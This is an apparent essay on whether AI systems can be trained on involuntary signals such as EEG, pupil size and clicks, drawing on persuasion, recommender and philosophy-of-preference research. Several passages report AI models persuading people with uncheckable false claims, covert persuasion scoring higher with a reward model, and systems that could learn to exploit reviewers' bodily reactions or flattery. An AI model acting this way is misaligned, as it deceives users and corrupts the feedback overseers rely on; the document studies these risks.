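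In a separate task, the system used people's deliberate ratings as feedback to make images more pleasant, raising the average rating from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the feedback didn't come from EEG, this result doesn't show that a system can control emotions through EEG. Li and colleagues also note that very different images can produce similar EEG responses. A system rewarded for a particular response might therefore produce it with an image that has little in common with what the developer wanted.

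Much of this optimisation ran without any viewers, using a model that predicts EEG from images. *Concept2Brain* (Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, July 2026) describes a more general tool of this kind, trained on the EEG of 88 people who had looked at a total of 360 photographs. The tool predicts each person's average brain response to a new picture or piece of text. For most photographs held back from training, the correlation between the predicted and real responses was above 0.6. Anyone can use the model through a website. The researchers built it to help scientists try out ideas before running expensive experiments, but a developer could also use it to search for content that produces a strong response.

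Even weak predictions could be useful for this. The researchers ran the model on 1,078 emotional pictures that it had not seen in training, and looked at a late brain wave that tends to be larger for emotionally arousing pictures. The correlation between the predicted size of this wave and how arousing people had rated the pictures was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. But suppose a system generates 1,000 pictures and keeps the one with the largest predicted wave. That prediction will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the relationship holds for extreme pictures, the chosen picture's expected arousal is

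$$0.23 \times 3.2 \approx 0.74$$

standard deviations above average, which puts it ahead of about 77% of pictures. The system could do this without recording anyone, and the viewer would see only the picture it chose.

The predictions also have weaknesses that would make this kind of search less effective. Santos-Mayo and colleagues advise extra caution with text, because they trained the model only on responses to pictures. For one erotic photograph, the correlation between the predicted and real responses was −0.2. A system that searches hard for large predicted responses will tend to find pictures that the model gets wrong, and real viewers may hardly react to them. The system's developer could fix this by testing some of the pictures on people and adding their responses to the training data, which would make the next search more effective.

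### Deliberate judgments can be manipulated too

Evidence that AI models are very persuasive complicates the case for deliberate judgments as the safer choice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including elite debaters and professional canvassers, in almost 19,000 conversations. In the political conversations, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

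The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI models supplied. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI model to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

People could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A reviewer could therefore think carefully about an answer and still approve it because it contains thirty claims that she has no time to check. Unlike the rater who discounts an alarming tone, she may not notice any reason to trust the answer less.

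Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If AI influence on reviewers' opinions of answers fades in the same way, a developer who collects ratings right after reviewers read the answers will record them when that influence is strongest. The study doesn't show why the effect faded. People may have forgotten the arguments rather than seen through them.

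Covert persuasion has had much less effect in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot that the researchers had built. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

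One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But the messages were also weak. Among people who received at least one message because they were in this group, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

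This is reassuring about a chatbot that follows a hidden instruction, but less so about one that learns from users' reactions. Velez and colleagues wrote the chatbot's instructions in advance and didn't train it on whether people changed their minds. They also scored covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages with a reward model, which estimates what users like. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. If a system had a reason to persuade people, training it on their ratings might therefore push it towards covert persuasion.

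### Which signals help people notice

The same experiment gives some evidence about which signals reveal an attempt at influence. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A developer who looked only at message counts would have seen nothing wrong, but asking people directly would have given a small warning. The differences in people's answers were only just statistically significant, so this is modest evidence in favour of asking.

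People can notice an attempt to influence them and still be influenced. They rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than a conversation about an unrelated topic, yet it changed their minds far more than the covert messages did. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument may be judging well, even if she knows it was meant to persuade her. It is more worrying when the claims are false and she can't check them.

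People are less able to notice when an AI system exploits their involuntary signals, because a reviewer usually doesn't know how her pupils or brain waves are responding. She might see that an answer is alarming, but she couldn't tell that her reaction to it had raised the system's score. Ramot's participants knew they were in a brain scanner and tried to work out what earned them rewards, but none of them came close. A reviewer who presses a thumbs-up button knows what she is rewarding, even if she has been misled about whether it deserves a reward.

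The neurofeedback and persuasion studies measured different kinds of influence, so their results can't be compared directly. A developer could make a direct comparison by training two copies of the same AI model, one on people's ratings and the other on their pupil responses. New readers would then use both copies without knowing which was which, say whether either seemed to be manipulating them, and judge the answers again after checking the facts.

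Other people can help the reviewer notice when a system is exploiting involuntary responses. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers change. This would also work for a system trained on involuntary signals if it had learned to use alarming words, because those words appear in the text. But if the system had learned to change the brightness of the screen or the timing of each word, an auditor who read only the text would miss those changes.

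Developers can protect both kinds of signal by limiting how the system can influence them. A cap on length would reduce the advantage AI models get from saying more, and showing the user the booking tool's error message would make the lie about the trip much less likely to work. Developers could also fix the screen's brightness so that it doesn't affect pupil size. But pupils also respond to the meaning of the words, which developers can't hold constant without preventing the system from answering.

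It is safer to keep involuntary signals out of the reward and use them only to check the trained system. Training then doesn't directly reward the system for triggering them. Some pressure to trigger them returns if the developer tests many versions and always releases the one with the best brain responses, because that also selects for the response. In the earlier example, a developer who chose between two finished systems using a signal that weights quality and arousal equally would still pick the one that writes answers like B.

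## What behaviour shows about preferences

A developer who uses clicks and brain responses to train or check a system has to infer people's wants from their behaviour. Economists have argued about this step since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to explain what people buy without mentioning their wants.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction people get from goods, which nobody knew how to measure. Samuelson wanted to replace it with rules about purchases that anyone could observe. Economists now call the best known of these rules the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys bundle $x$ when she could have afforded a different bundle $y$, she has revealed a preference for $x$. She should then buy $y$ only when she can't afford $x$. In symbols,

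$$p_x \cdot x \ge p_x \cdot y \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_y \cdot x > p_y \cdot y$$

where $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the prices at which she bought each bundle, and each product is what a bundle costs at those prices.

Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2, and she spends $8 on two coffees and three teas. Four coffees and one tea would have cost $6. The prices then swap, and she spends $9 on four coffees and one tea, although her earlier basket would now cost $7. She has broken the axiom, because each time she turned down a cheaper basket that she chose the other time. No fixed preference for one basket over the other fits both purchases.

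*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics, but his successors found better ways to calculate it. In 1950 Houthakker showed that if a person's choices meet some further conditions, an economist can describe her as maximising a utility function. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use these methods to predict choices they haven't observed, much as a recommender system uses old clicks to predict new ones.

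The axiom tests only whether choices are consistent. A reviewer who approves every answer without reading it is perfectly consistent.

In 1973 the economist Amartya Sen objected that choices reflect beliefs, habits and duties as well as preferences. In Beck's example of a mistaken belief, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Someone who treats this choice as a preference will wrongly conclude that Sam wanted wasabi. The reviewer who clicks "approve" for the forty-first time may be acting out of habit. She may also approve a blunt answer that she dislikes because her employer's guidelines put accuracy before tone. Sen also thought that economists had become too suspicious of asking people what they want and not suspicious enough of inferences from behaviour.

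John Harsanyi, another economist, later distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her behaviour shows her manifest preferences, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Sam's manifest preference is to eat the wasabi, but her true preference is presumably to avoid it. Her case is easy because one fact would change her mind. For most questions, nobody knows what a fully informed person would want, so a developer who appeals to true preferences has to estimate them.

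Some philosophers still defend the revealed view. Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know something about a person's beliefs, but only to describe the person's options correctly. On this account, Sam chose "a spoonful of what looked like avocado", and her preference for that option can still be nothing more than a pattern in her choices.

In another of Thoma's examples, discussed by Beck, someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday to stay calm for an important meeting. To treat her choices as consistent, an economist has to attribute to her preferences over options as specific as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people usually have such detailed attitudes in their heads, and concludes that these preferences are better understood as descriptions of choice than as mental states.

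Beck replies that economists can treat preferences as mental states, defined by their causes and effects, without knowing how the brain produces them. And if a preference were only a pattern of choice, it couldn't explain any choice. "She ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" would mean little more than that she orders vegetarian food. The philosopher Guala takes a position between these views, holding that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can arise from different underlying processes.

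Thoma's version is probably enough for forecasting sales. A developer who trains an AI system on people's choices needs more than a forecast, because she intends to give people more of whatever they choose. Their tendency to choose something doesn't yet show that more of it would make them better off, or even happier.

### Why the same behaviour fits opposite goals

Behaviour alone can't even determine whether a person wants something or wants its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. They call this complete description of her behaviour her policy, $\pi$. It results from two things that the observer can't see. One is her reward function $R$, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation. The other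 is her planner $p$, which covers everything that turns her goals into actions, including her skills, mistakes and biases. Together they produce the policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer has to recover both $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$. This is like having to name two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten.

Suppose a reviewer approves every long answer and rejects every short one. At least three descriptions fit her perfectly.

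| Reviewer | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Approving long answers and rejecting short ones | Takes the action she values most |
| Anti-rational | Rejecting long answers and approving short ones | Takes the action she values least |
| Without goals | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule: approve long, reject short |

All three reviewers can be constructed for any policy. For the rational reviewer, $R$ assigns 1 point to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and $p$ picks the action with the most points. For the anti-rational reviewer, $R$ has a minus sign in front of it and $p$ picks the action with the fewest points. For the reviewer without goals, $R$ is zero and $p$ contains the whole policy. More observations can't distinguish the three, because they would do the same thing in every situation. To please the reviewer, a system would have to write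 long answers for the first and short ones for the second, and could write anything for the third.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any program that contains a planner and a reward function can obtain the policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code then turn that policy into any of the three reviewers above, so none of them can be much more complicated than the simplest description that fits.

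A realistic description is probably longer, because it has to include the strength of each of the reviewer's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would need details of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this point but don't prove it. Their result about simplicity also assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as finding the largest of several numbers, take little code.

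Even if the realistic description of a person turns out to be short, a description that gives her the opposite goal is almost as short. It reverses her reward function and makes her planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward function it receives. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so neither her behaviour nor simplicity shows which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people value or how rational they are that observation can't supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. When a student fails an exam she could have passed, her friends don't infer that she wanted to fail.

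Developers can't always tell what a reviewer wants from what she approves. A reviewer who approves long answers may simply like length, or she may care about accuracy, lack the time to check it, and use length as a shortcut. She would click the same way in either case, but a liking for length is a reason to train the system to write more, while a lack of time is a reason to give her more time or better tools.

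Learning from ratings requires normative assumptions too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that a developer has to assume a model of how people express their preferences. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the developer assumes that people are more likely to pick the answer they value more. The comparisons can't rule out the opposite, that people tend to pick the answer they value less, because that assumption predicts exactly the same choices if the sign of every score is reversed.

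Asking people still has practical advantages over watching them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a developer can choose questions that separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, and that people often don't behave in the way they would want a machine to behave. The developer could show the reviewer two answers of equal length, only one of them accurate, or ask why the reviewer rejected the short one. A written reason is also behaviour, so the proof applies to it too. But interpreting it requires only the assumption that people usually mean what they write, which most of social life already depends on.

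### Whether brain data settles the question

A brain recording shows part of the process that produces the behaviour. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't have this information, so the proof doesn't directly cover brain recordings. If a recording showed that the reviewer weighed both options before each click, it would be evidence against her following a fixed rule. If it showed that she had settled on "approve" before reaching the second paragraph, it would suggest that she was using a shortcut.

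These are discoveries about her planner. To learn about her goals, a researcher also has to know which brain activity represents value. The same response can have several causes, and even if it tracks value, a strong response could mean either that she values the answer highly or that she wants to avoid it. Inferring her goals from brain data therefore requires the same kind of added assumption, which the deliberately given labels provided in the decoding experiments.

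Some of these assumptions are modest, such as the assumption that preferences generally change more slowly than beliefs. If a reviewer's brain response to an answer disappears as soon as she learns that a surprising claim is true, the response more likely reflected what she believed than what she wanted. A developer could test such assumptions individually, but would still need people's reports at some point to know whether the interpretation was right.

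Philosophers who regard preferences as real mental states don't necessarily think that brain data can replace them. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons, which scientists treat as real but can't observe directly. But they reject the view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states. If Guala is right that different processes can produce the same preference, two people who want the same thing may show different brain activity, which would be one more reason for decoders to transfer poorly from person to person.

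### How use can rise while value falls

An observer can do better by stating the assumption and working out what follows from it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A host who refills the bowl may not be helping her, though refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

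Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to what is in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the person's real ones. A user views items on a platform one at a time. With probability $p$, an item appeals to system 1, and she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 gains an average value of $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability $q$. For each item she views, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

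A visit therefore has two phases. For the first $1/(1-q)$ items, on average, she wants to be there and gains $v-W$ from each. She has then had enough, but continues for as long as the items keep catching system 1. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and she loses $W$ on each. The expected length of the visit, $T$, and its net value to her, $S$, are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

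If $S$ would be negative, system 2 sees this coming and she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more compulsive but no better.

| Chance that an item catches system 1 ($p$) | Average items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

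A platform that measured only the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ changes, visits are longest at the value of $p$ where the user gains nothing from them.

Visits can also get longer because the content has become more satisfying. If $p$ stays at 0 and $q$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the average visit again grows from 5 items to 10, but its net value doubles from 5 to 10. The platform records ten items in both cases, so it can't tell whether a visit was worth 10 or nothing.

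Compulsive content isn't always bad for the user, because the features that make it compulsive may also make it more valuable. Suppose $v$ rises steadily from 2 to 3 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. The net value of a visit then peaks at about 6.5, when $p$ is 0.55 and the user views about 6 items. Up to that point, the platform helps her by lengthening her visits. After that, visits keep getting longer but their net value falls, reaching zero at an average of 14.5 items.

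Kleinberg and colleagues get this result even though they assume that the platform wants to benefit its users. The platform goes wrong only because it treats use as a measure of benefit. It could learn something from whether users come back, since system 2 makes that decision. But in the model, a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something, not how much.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the model, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's true preferences. Someone else could describe the party guest as a person who loves chips and feels needlessly guilty about them, and her behaviour at the party wouldn't show which description was right. For most people who complain about the hours they spend scrolling, Kleinberg and colleagues' description seems more plausible, largely because of what those people say about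 it.

Many involuntary signals probably resemble system 1 more than system 2, because they occur before the person has time to think. A developer who rewards a quick response to each new item may therefore be raising $p$. A signal of boredom could have the opposite effect if it showed when system 2 wanted to stop, but a decoder would first have to distinguish it from dislike of a single item.

### Why better predictions may not help

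A year later, three proponents of these ideas and an economist, Jens Ludwig, applied this reasoning to other uses of behavioural data in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023). They compare behaviour to the echoes that a submarine's sonar picks up. Converting an echo's return time into a distance requires knowing how sound travels through water at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring a preference from a click similarly requires a theory of how preferences produce clicks. Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem because the developer has to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state behind it.

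More data improves predictions of the behaviour without solving that problem. Developers usually train systems that read X-rays on radiologists' past diagnoses. But radiologists get tired, and their errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A system that learns to predict their diagnoses will learn these errors too. To correct for them, the developer would need to know how long the radiologist had been working before each diagnosis, and Kleinberg et al. believe that such datasets typically don't include this.

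An AI company that collects ratings could easily record how many answers a reviewer has already judged that day. Pupil size or EEG might measure her fatigue or attention more directly. The company could use such involuntary signals to decide how much weight to give a rating, without needing them to reveal what the reviewer wants. That is less ambitious than reading her preferences from her brain, and probably more realistic.

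Kleinberg et al. also accept that quick responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. An experienced editor may spot a bad sentence before she can say what is wrong with it, and may talk herself out of the correction if she thinks too long. So before discarding someone's fast reactions, a developer has to know whether that person has had the chance to learn from mistakes in that kind of task.

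### Quick reactions on Facebook and Twitter

If quick behaviour contains biases that people don't want, algorithms trained on it should be more biased than those trained on slower choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this first in a laboratory. Participants chose between films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested someone from the participant's own group or a different one, and told some participants to choose in a hurry. Participants tended to favour recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first algorithm ranked recommendations from the other group lower than the second did.

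Their model shows how a small bias in clicks can reorder a whole feed. Let $u$ be how much a person values a post, and let $b$ be the bias against posts from another group. The chance of a click is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-b)}}$$

with $b = 0$ for her own group. If she values two posts equally, at $u = 1$, she clicks on the one from her own group 73% of the time. With a bias of 0.2 when she takes her time, she clicks on the other post 69% of the time, and with a bias of 0.5 when she is hurrying, 62%. An own-group post that she values at only 0.6 gets a click 65% of the time. An algorithm that ranks posts by clicks from hurried users would therefore place this post above one from the other group that she values much more. People also tend to start at the top of a list, so the ranking can make their next choices more biased still.

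Agan and colleagues then audited two of Facebook's algorithms in the United States. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from how people react as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from people's decisions about whom to add, which users reported making less automatically. The researchers asked participants how much they wanted to see each post or add each person, and compared the answers with Facebook's rankings.

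News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even when the user wanted to see both equally. On average, own-group posts in the quarter that users least wanted to see ranked nearly as high as other-group posts in the next quarter up. The researchers detected no bias in friend suggestions. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindu and Muslim users.

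Participants might have overstated how much they wanted to see posts from other groups because they didn't want to look prejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that nobody had told participants the study was about discrimination. The same pretence should have made the friend suggestions look biased too, and it didn't. A more serious limit is that the two algorithms differ in many ways besides the behaviour they learn from, and the researchers couldn't inspect either one. The laboratory experiment isolates the effect of hurrying much better, while the audit suggests that the same pattern exists on a platform with billions of users.

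The evidence from Twitter is more mixed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

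The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet participants wanted the selected tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement and stated preferences clearly conflicted only for political tweets, where participants wanted the algorithm's selection less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to what people say they want on many subjects, but a poor one when the content makes them angry.

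Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, but the hostility fell almost entirely because people left out attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and there were fewer tweets from political opponents.

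This differs from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced the advantage of people's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a deliberate preference, while favouring one's race or religion is more often automatic. If so, replacing quick reactions with considered answers would remove some biases and strengthen others. Their evidence on this is limited because each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, people saw much less hostility towards the other side without seeing more from their own.

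### When choices predict better than instructions

People who know what they want may still be bad at putting it into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether AI models learn more from people's choices or from their written instructions. Each of the 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI model to make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 either a participant's earlier choices or their instructions, and asked it to predict the new choices.

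| What the AI model received | Share of new choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from her earlier choices | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically reliable but small, about 0.4 of a choice per person out of 13. The model did as well with only two earlier choices as with the written instructions, as long as those choices weren't easy. Instructions written by AI worked about as well as the choices themselves, which suggests that words can convey this information but people struggle to find the right ones. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI model's.

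The results also varied widely between participants. Earlier choices were the better predictor for 46% of participants, instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants had to pick one of the two for the AI model to use on their behalf. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better predictor, which isn't reliably different from guessing.

Choices had the biggest advantage over instructions for people who departed from the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. According to the theory, she should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40, because each probability is a quarter of what it was. Many people reverse their preference and choose the $40. Participants who showed no such reversals were about equally predictable from choices and instructions. Each additional reversal, up to four, lowered the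 accuracy of predictions by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices.

Ellis and Huang judged each source by how well it predicted participants' later choices, not by whether participants endorsed the result. If someone reverses her preference in the first set of lotteries and again in the second, a model that copies the reversal scores higher. If she had written "always take the higher average payment" because she wanted to stop making such choices, a model that followed her instruction would score lower for doing what she asked. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that comparisons become harder when people's statements and choices may differ, for example because of impatience, since it is then unclear which shows their true preferences.

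The choices in this experiment were also deliberate. Participants could see each lottery's average payment and how much the payments varied, they knew that an AI model would learn from their answers, and real money depended on the result. The finding is good evidence that developers should collect considered choices as well as written instructions. We can infer much less from it about clicks made while scrolling, and nothing about pupils or brain waves. To measure endorsement, the researchers could have shown participants the 25% of questions on which the two versions of Claude disagreed, explained both answers, and asked which one they wanted to keep.

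## Whether endorsement on reflection gives a judgment more authority

A developer who asks people which answers they want to keep learns what they endorse. Endorsement might simply be better evidence than a quick choice or a brain response. It might also have more authority, so that a system should act on it even when another signal is more accurate. One argument for this has three premises:

1. An overseer's feedback may direct an AI system because it expresses her will.
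2. Only what she would stand by on reflection expresses her will.
3. Involuntary signals do not depend on what she would stand by.

It follows that involuntary signals may inform a system but may not direct it.

The third premise is about dependence because a brain response can match the reviewer's considered view by luck. Her EEG may show an error response to a sentence she would also reject after thinking about it, but the same response would have occurred if she had thought again and found the sentence correct.

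All three premises are too strong as they stand, though a weaker version of the conclusion survives.

### People who give feedback as part of a job

The claim that feedback counts because it expresses a person's will fits someone who uses an AI assistant for her own affairs. If she wants a shorter letter, the assistant should shorten it, because the letter is hers. The claim fits a paid reviewer less well. When her employer's guidelines lead her to approve an answer she dislikes, her rating still counts, although it expresses the employer's policy and not her taste. Her authority comes from the job and is limited to it. If she thinks the guidelines are wrong, she can object, but she isn't entitled to change them by rating against them.

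In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against treating anyone's preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and that people may be unable to weigh some values against each other on a single scale. The standard theory of rational choice also doesn't restrict which preferences are acceptable, so a person with cruel preferences can count as perfectly rational. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

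If they are right, a rating directs a system because the agreed standards give reviewers the job of applying them, not because it reveals what the reviewer wants. A widened pupil wouldn't direct a system for that reason either. Deliberate judgments keep a special role because people can't negotiate without proposing terms, objecting and giving reasons. But somebody still has to decide who has a stake, and reviewers still have to interpret standards such as "be helpful".

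A more modest premise would be that feedback may direct a system when someone entitled to give it does so on purpose. This covers the reviewer who follows guidelines she dislikes. It also covers her pressing a stop button in a panic, which a system should obey without waiting for anyone to reflect.

### The addict who wishes he had no craving

The idea that a person's will is what she would stand by owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are about a person's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she also wishes she didn't want one, she has a second-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to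 act.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug and also wants to stay off it. He wants to act on the second desire, but the craving is too strong and he takes the drug. Frankfurt uses "will" for whichever desire moves someone to act, so the craving is the addict's will, but it isn't the will he wants to have. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The argument about oversight depends on the idea of a will that a person wants to have.

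A sensor that measured craving might give the same reading for both men. Detecting an inner conflict wouldn't separate them either, because a wanton can have contradictory desires too, as *Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, points out. The men differ in which desire, if any, they want to win, and the easiest way to learn that is to ask them. A reviewer who enjoys flattering answers but wishes she didn't is in the unwilling addict's position. If a developer rewarded a system for the pleasure her body shows, the system would learn to give her more of the flattery she wishes she didn't enjoy.

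Frankfurt also describes someone whose will matches his second-order volitions, the will he wants to have, by "only a happy chance" (quoted in Pomona College's course notes). This person still lacks free will because he didn't bring about the match. An involuntary signal that agrees with the reviewer's considered view has the same defect, because the reviewer didn't bring about the agreement.

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are still only desires. Adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without showing why one of them should prevail. Suppose the reviewer enjoys flattery, wishes she didn't, and also wishes she would stop policing her own pleasures. If the higher desire always prevails, her last wish overrides the one before it, until she forms a further wish about the last. Frankfurt had already anticipated this regress and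 argued that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one desire. If so, the commitment gives that desire its authority, whatever the desire's level.

Watson instead distinguishes what a person values from what she merely wants. The reviewer's judgment that accurate answers are better is about answers, not her desires, so it doesn't need a higher-order desire to support it. Flattery influences her, but she doesn't think it makes an answer better. This version is also easier to use, because a developer can ask reviewers what makes an answer good without asking how they feel about their own desires.

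There is also a case for acting on such judgments once she has made them. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) holds that rational agency rests on a kind of trust in one's own judgment, and that someone who acts against her judgment shows an irrational mistrust of herself. People do need some of this trust, or they would have to reopen every decision when the time came to act on it. But a person can also trust a judgment that she would have done much better to ignore.

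### Huckleberry Finn's feelings and his conscience

The best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, which *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) brought into moral philosophy. Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him. Nobody has taught him that slavery is wrong, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner. He decides to report Jim and feels better at once. As he sets off in a canoe, Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Huck feels sick but keeps paddling. Two men hunting for escaped slaves then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says, "He's white."

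Bennett observes that Huck's reasons all favor turning Jim in. The only thing he has against them is sympathy, which he regards as weakness. Yet this sympathy, in effect a bodily reaction, leads him to the right answer when his considered judgment is appalling.

Suppose an AI assistant is steering the canoe. Huck has told it to head for the shore, and a sensor shows that the order is making him sick. His nausea is the more accurate guide to what he ought to do, but the assistant can know this only if it already knows that slavery is wrong, and then it doesn't need the sensor. If it always followed the body when body and judgment conflicted, it would fail in another of Bennett's examples, in which a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to a doctor. Out of sympathy she wants to hold on to him, but she would be wrong to do so. Her distress and Huck's might look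 the same to a sensor.

The assistant should still refuse to help Huck betray Jim because of what would happen to Jim. That reason would be just as strong if Huck felt calm, so the refusal doesn't depend on his nausea having more authority than his order. Nobody had the authority to hand Jim over, whether by an order or an involuntary signal. The case is good evidence that a considered judgment can be badly wrong, but it gives little support for letting feelings direct decisions instead.

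Nomy Arpaly's conclusion is more favourable to feelings. Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgment akrasia, and Arpaly calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia" because he does right by acting that way. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Huck deserves praise because he responds to the right moral reasons, even though he can't recognise them as moral. According to Metapsychology's review, Arpaly also thinks that acting against one's best judgment can be rational when ignorance or bias has distorted that judgment. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes and criticises a wider family of theories, which hold that people are responsible for whatever conduct reveals their true values, whether or not they endorse those values or know they have them.

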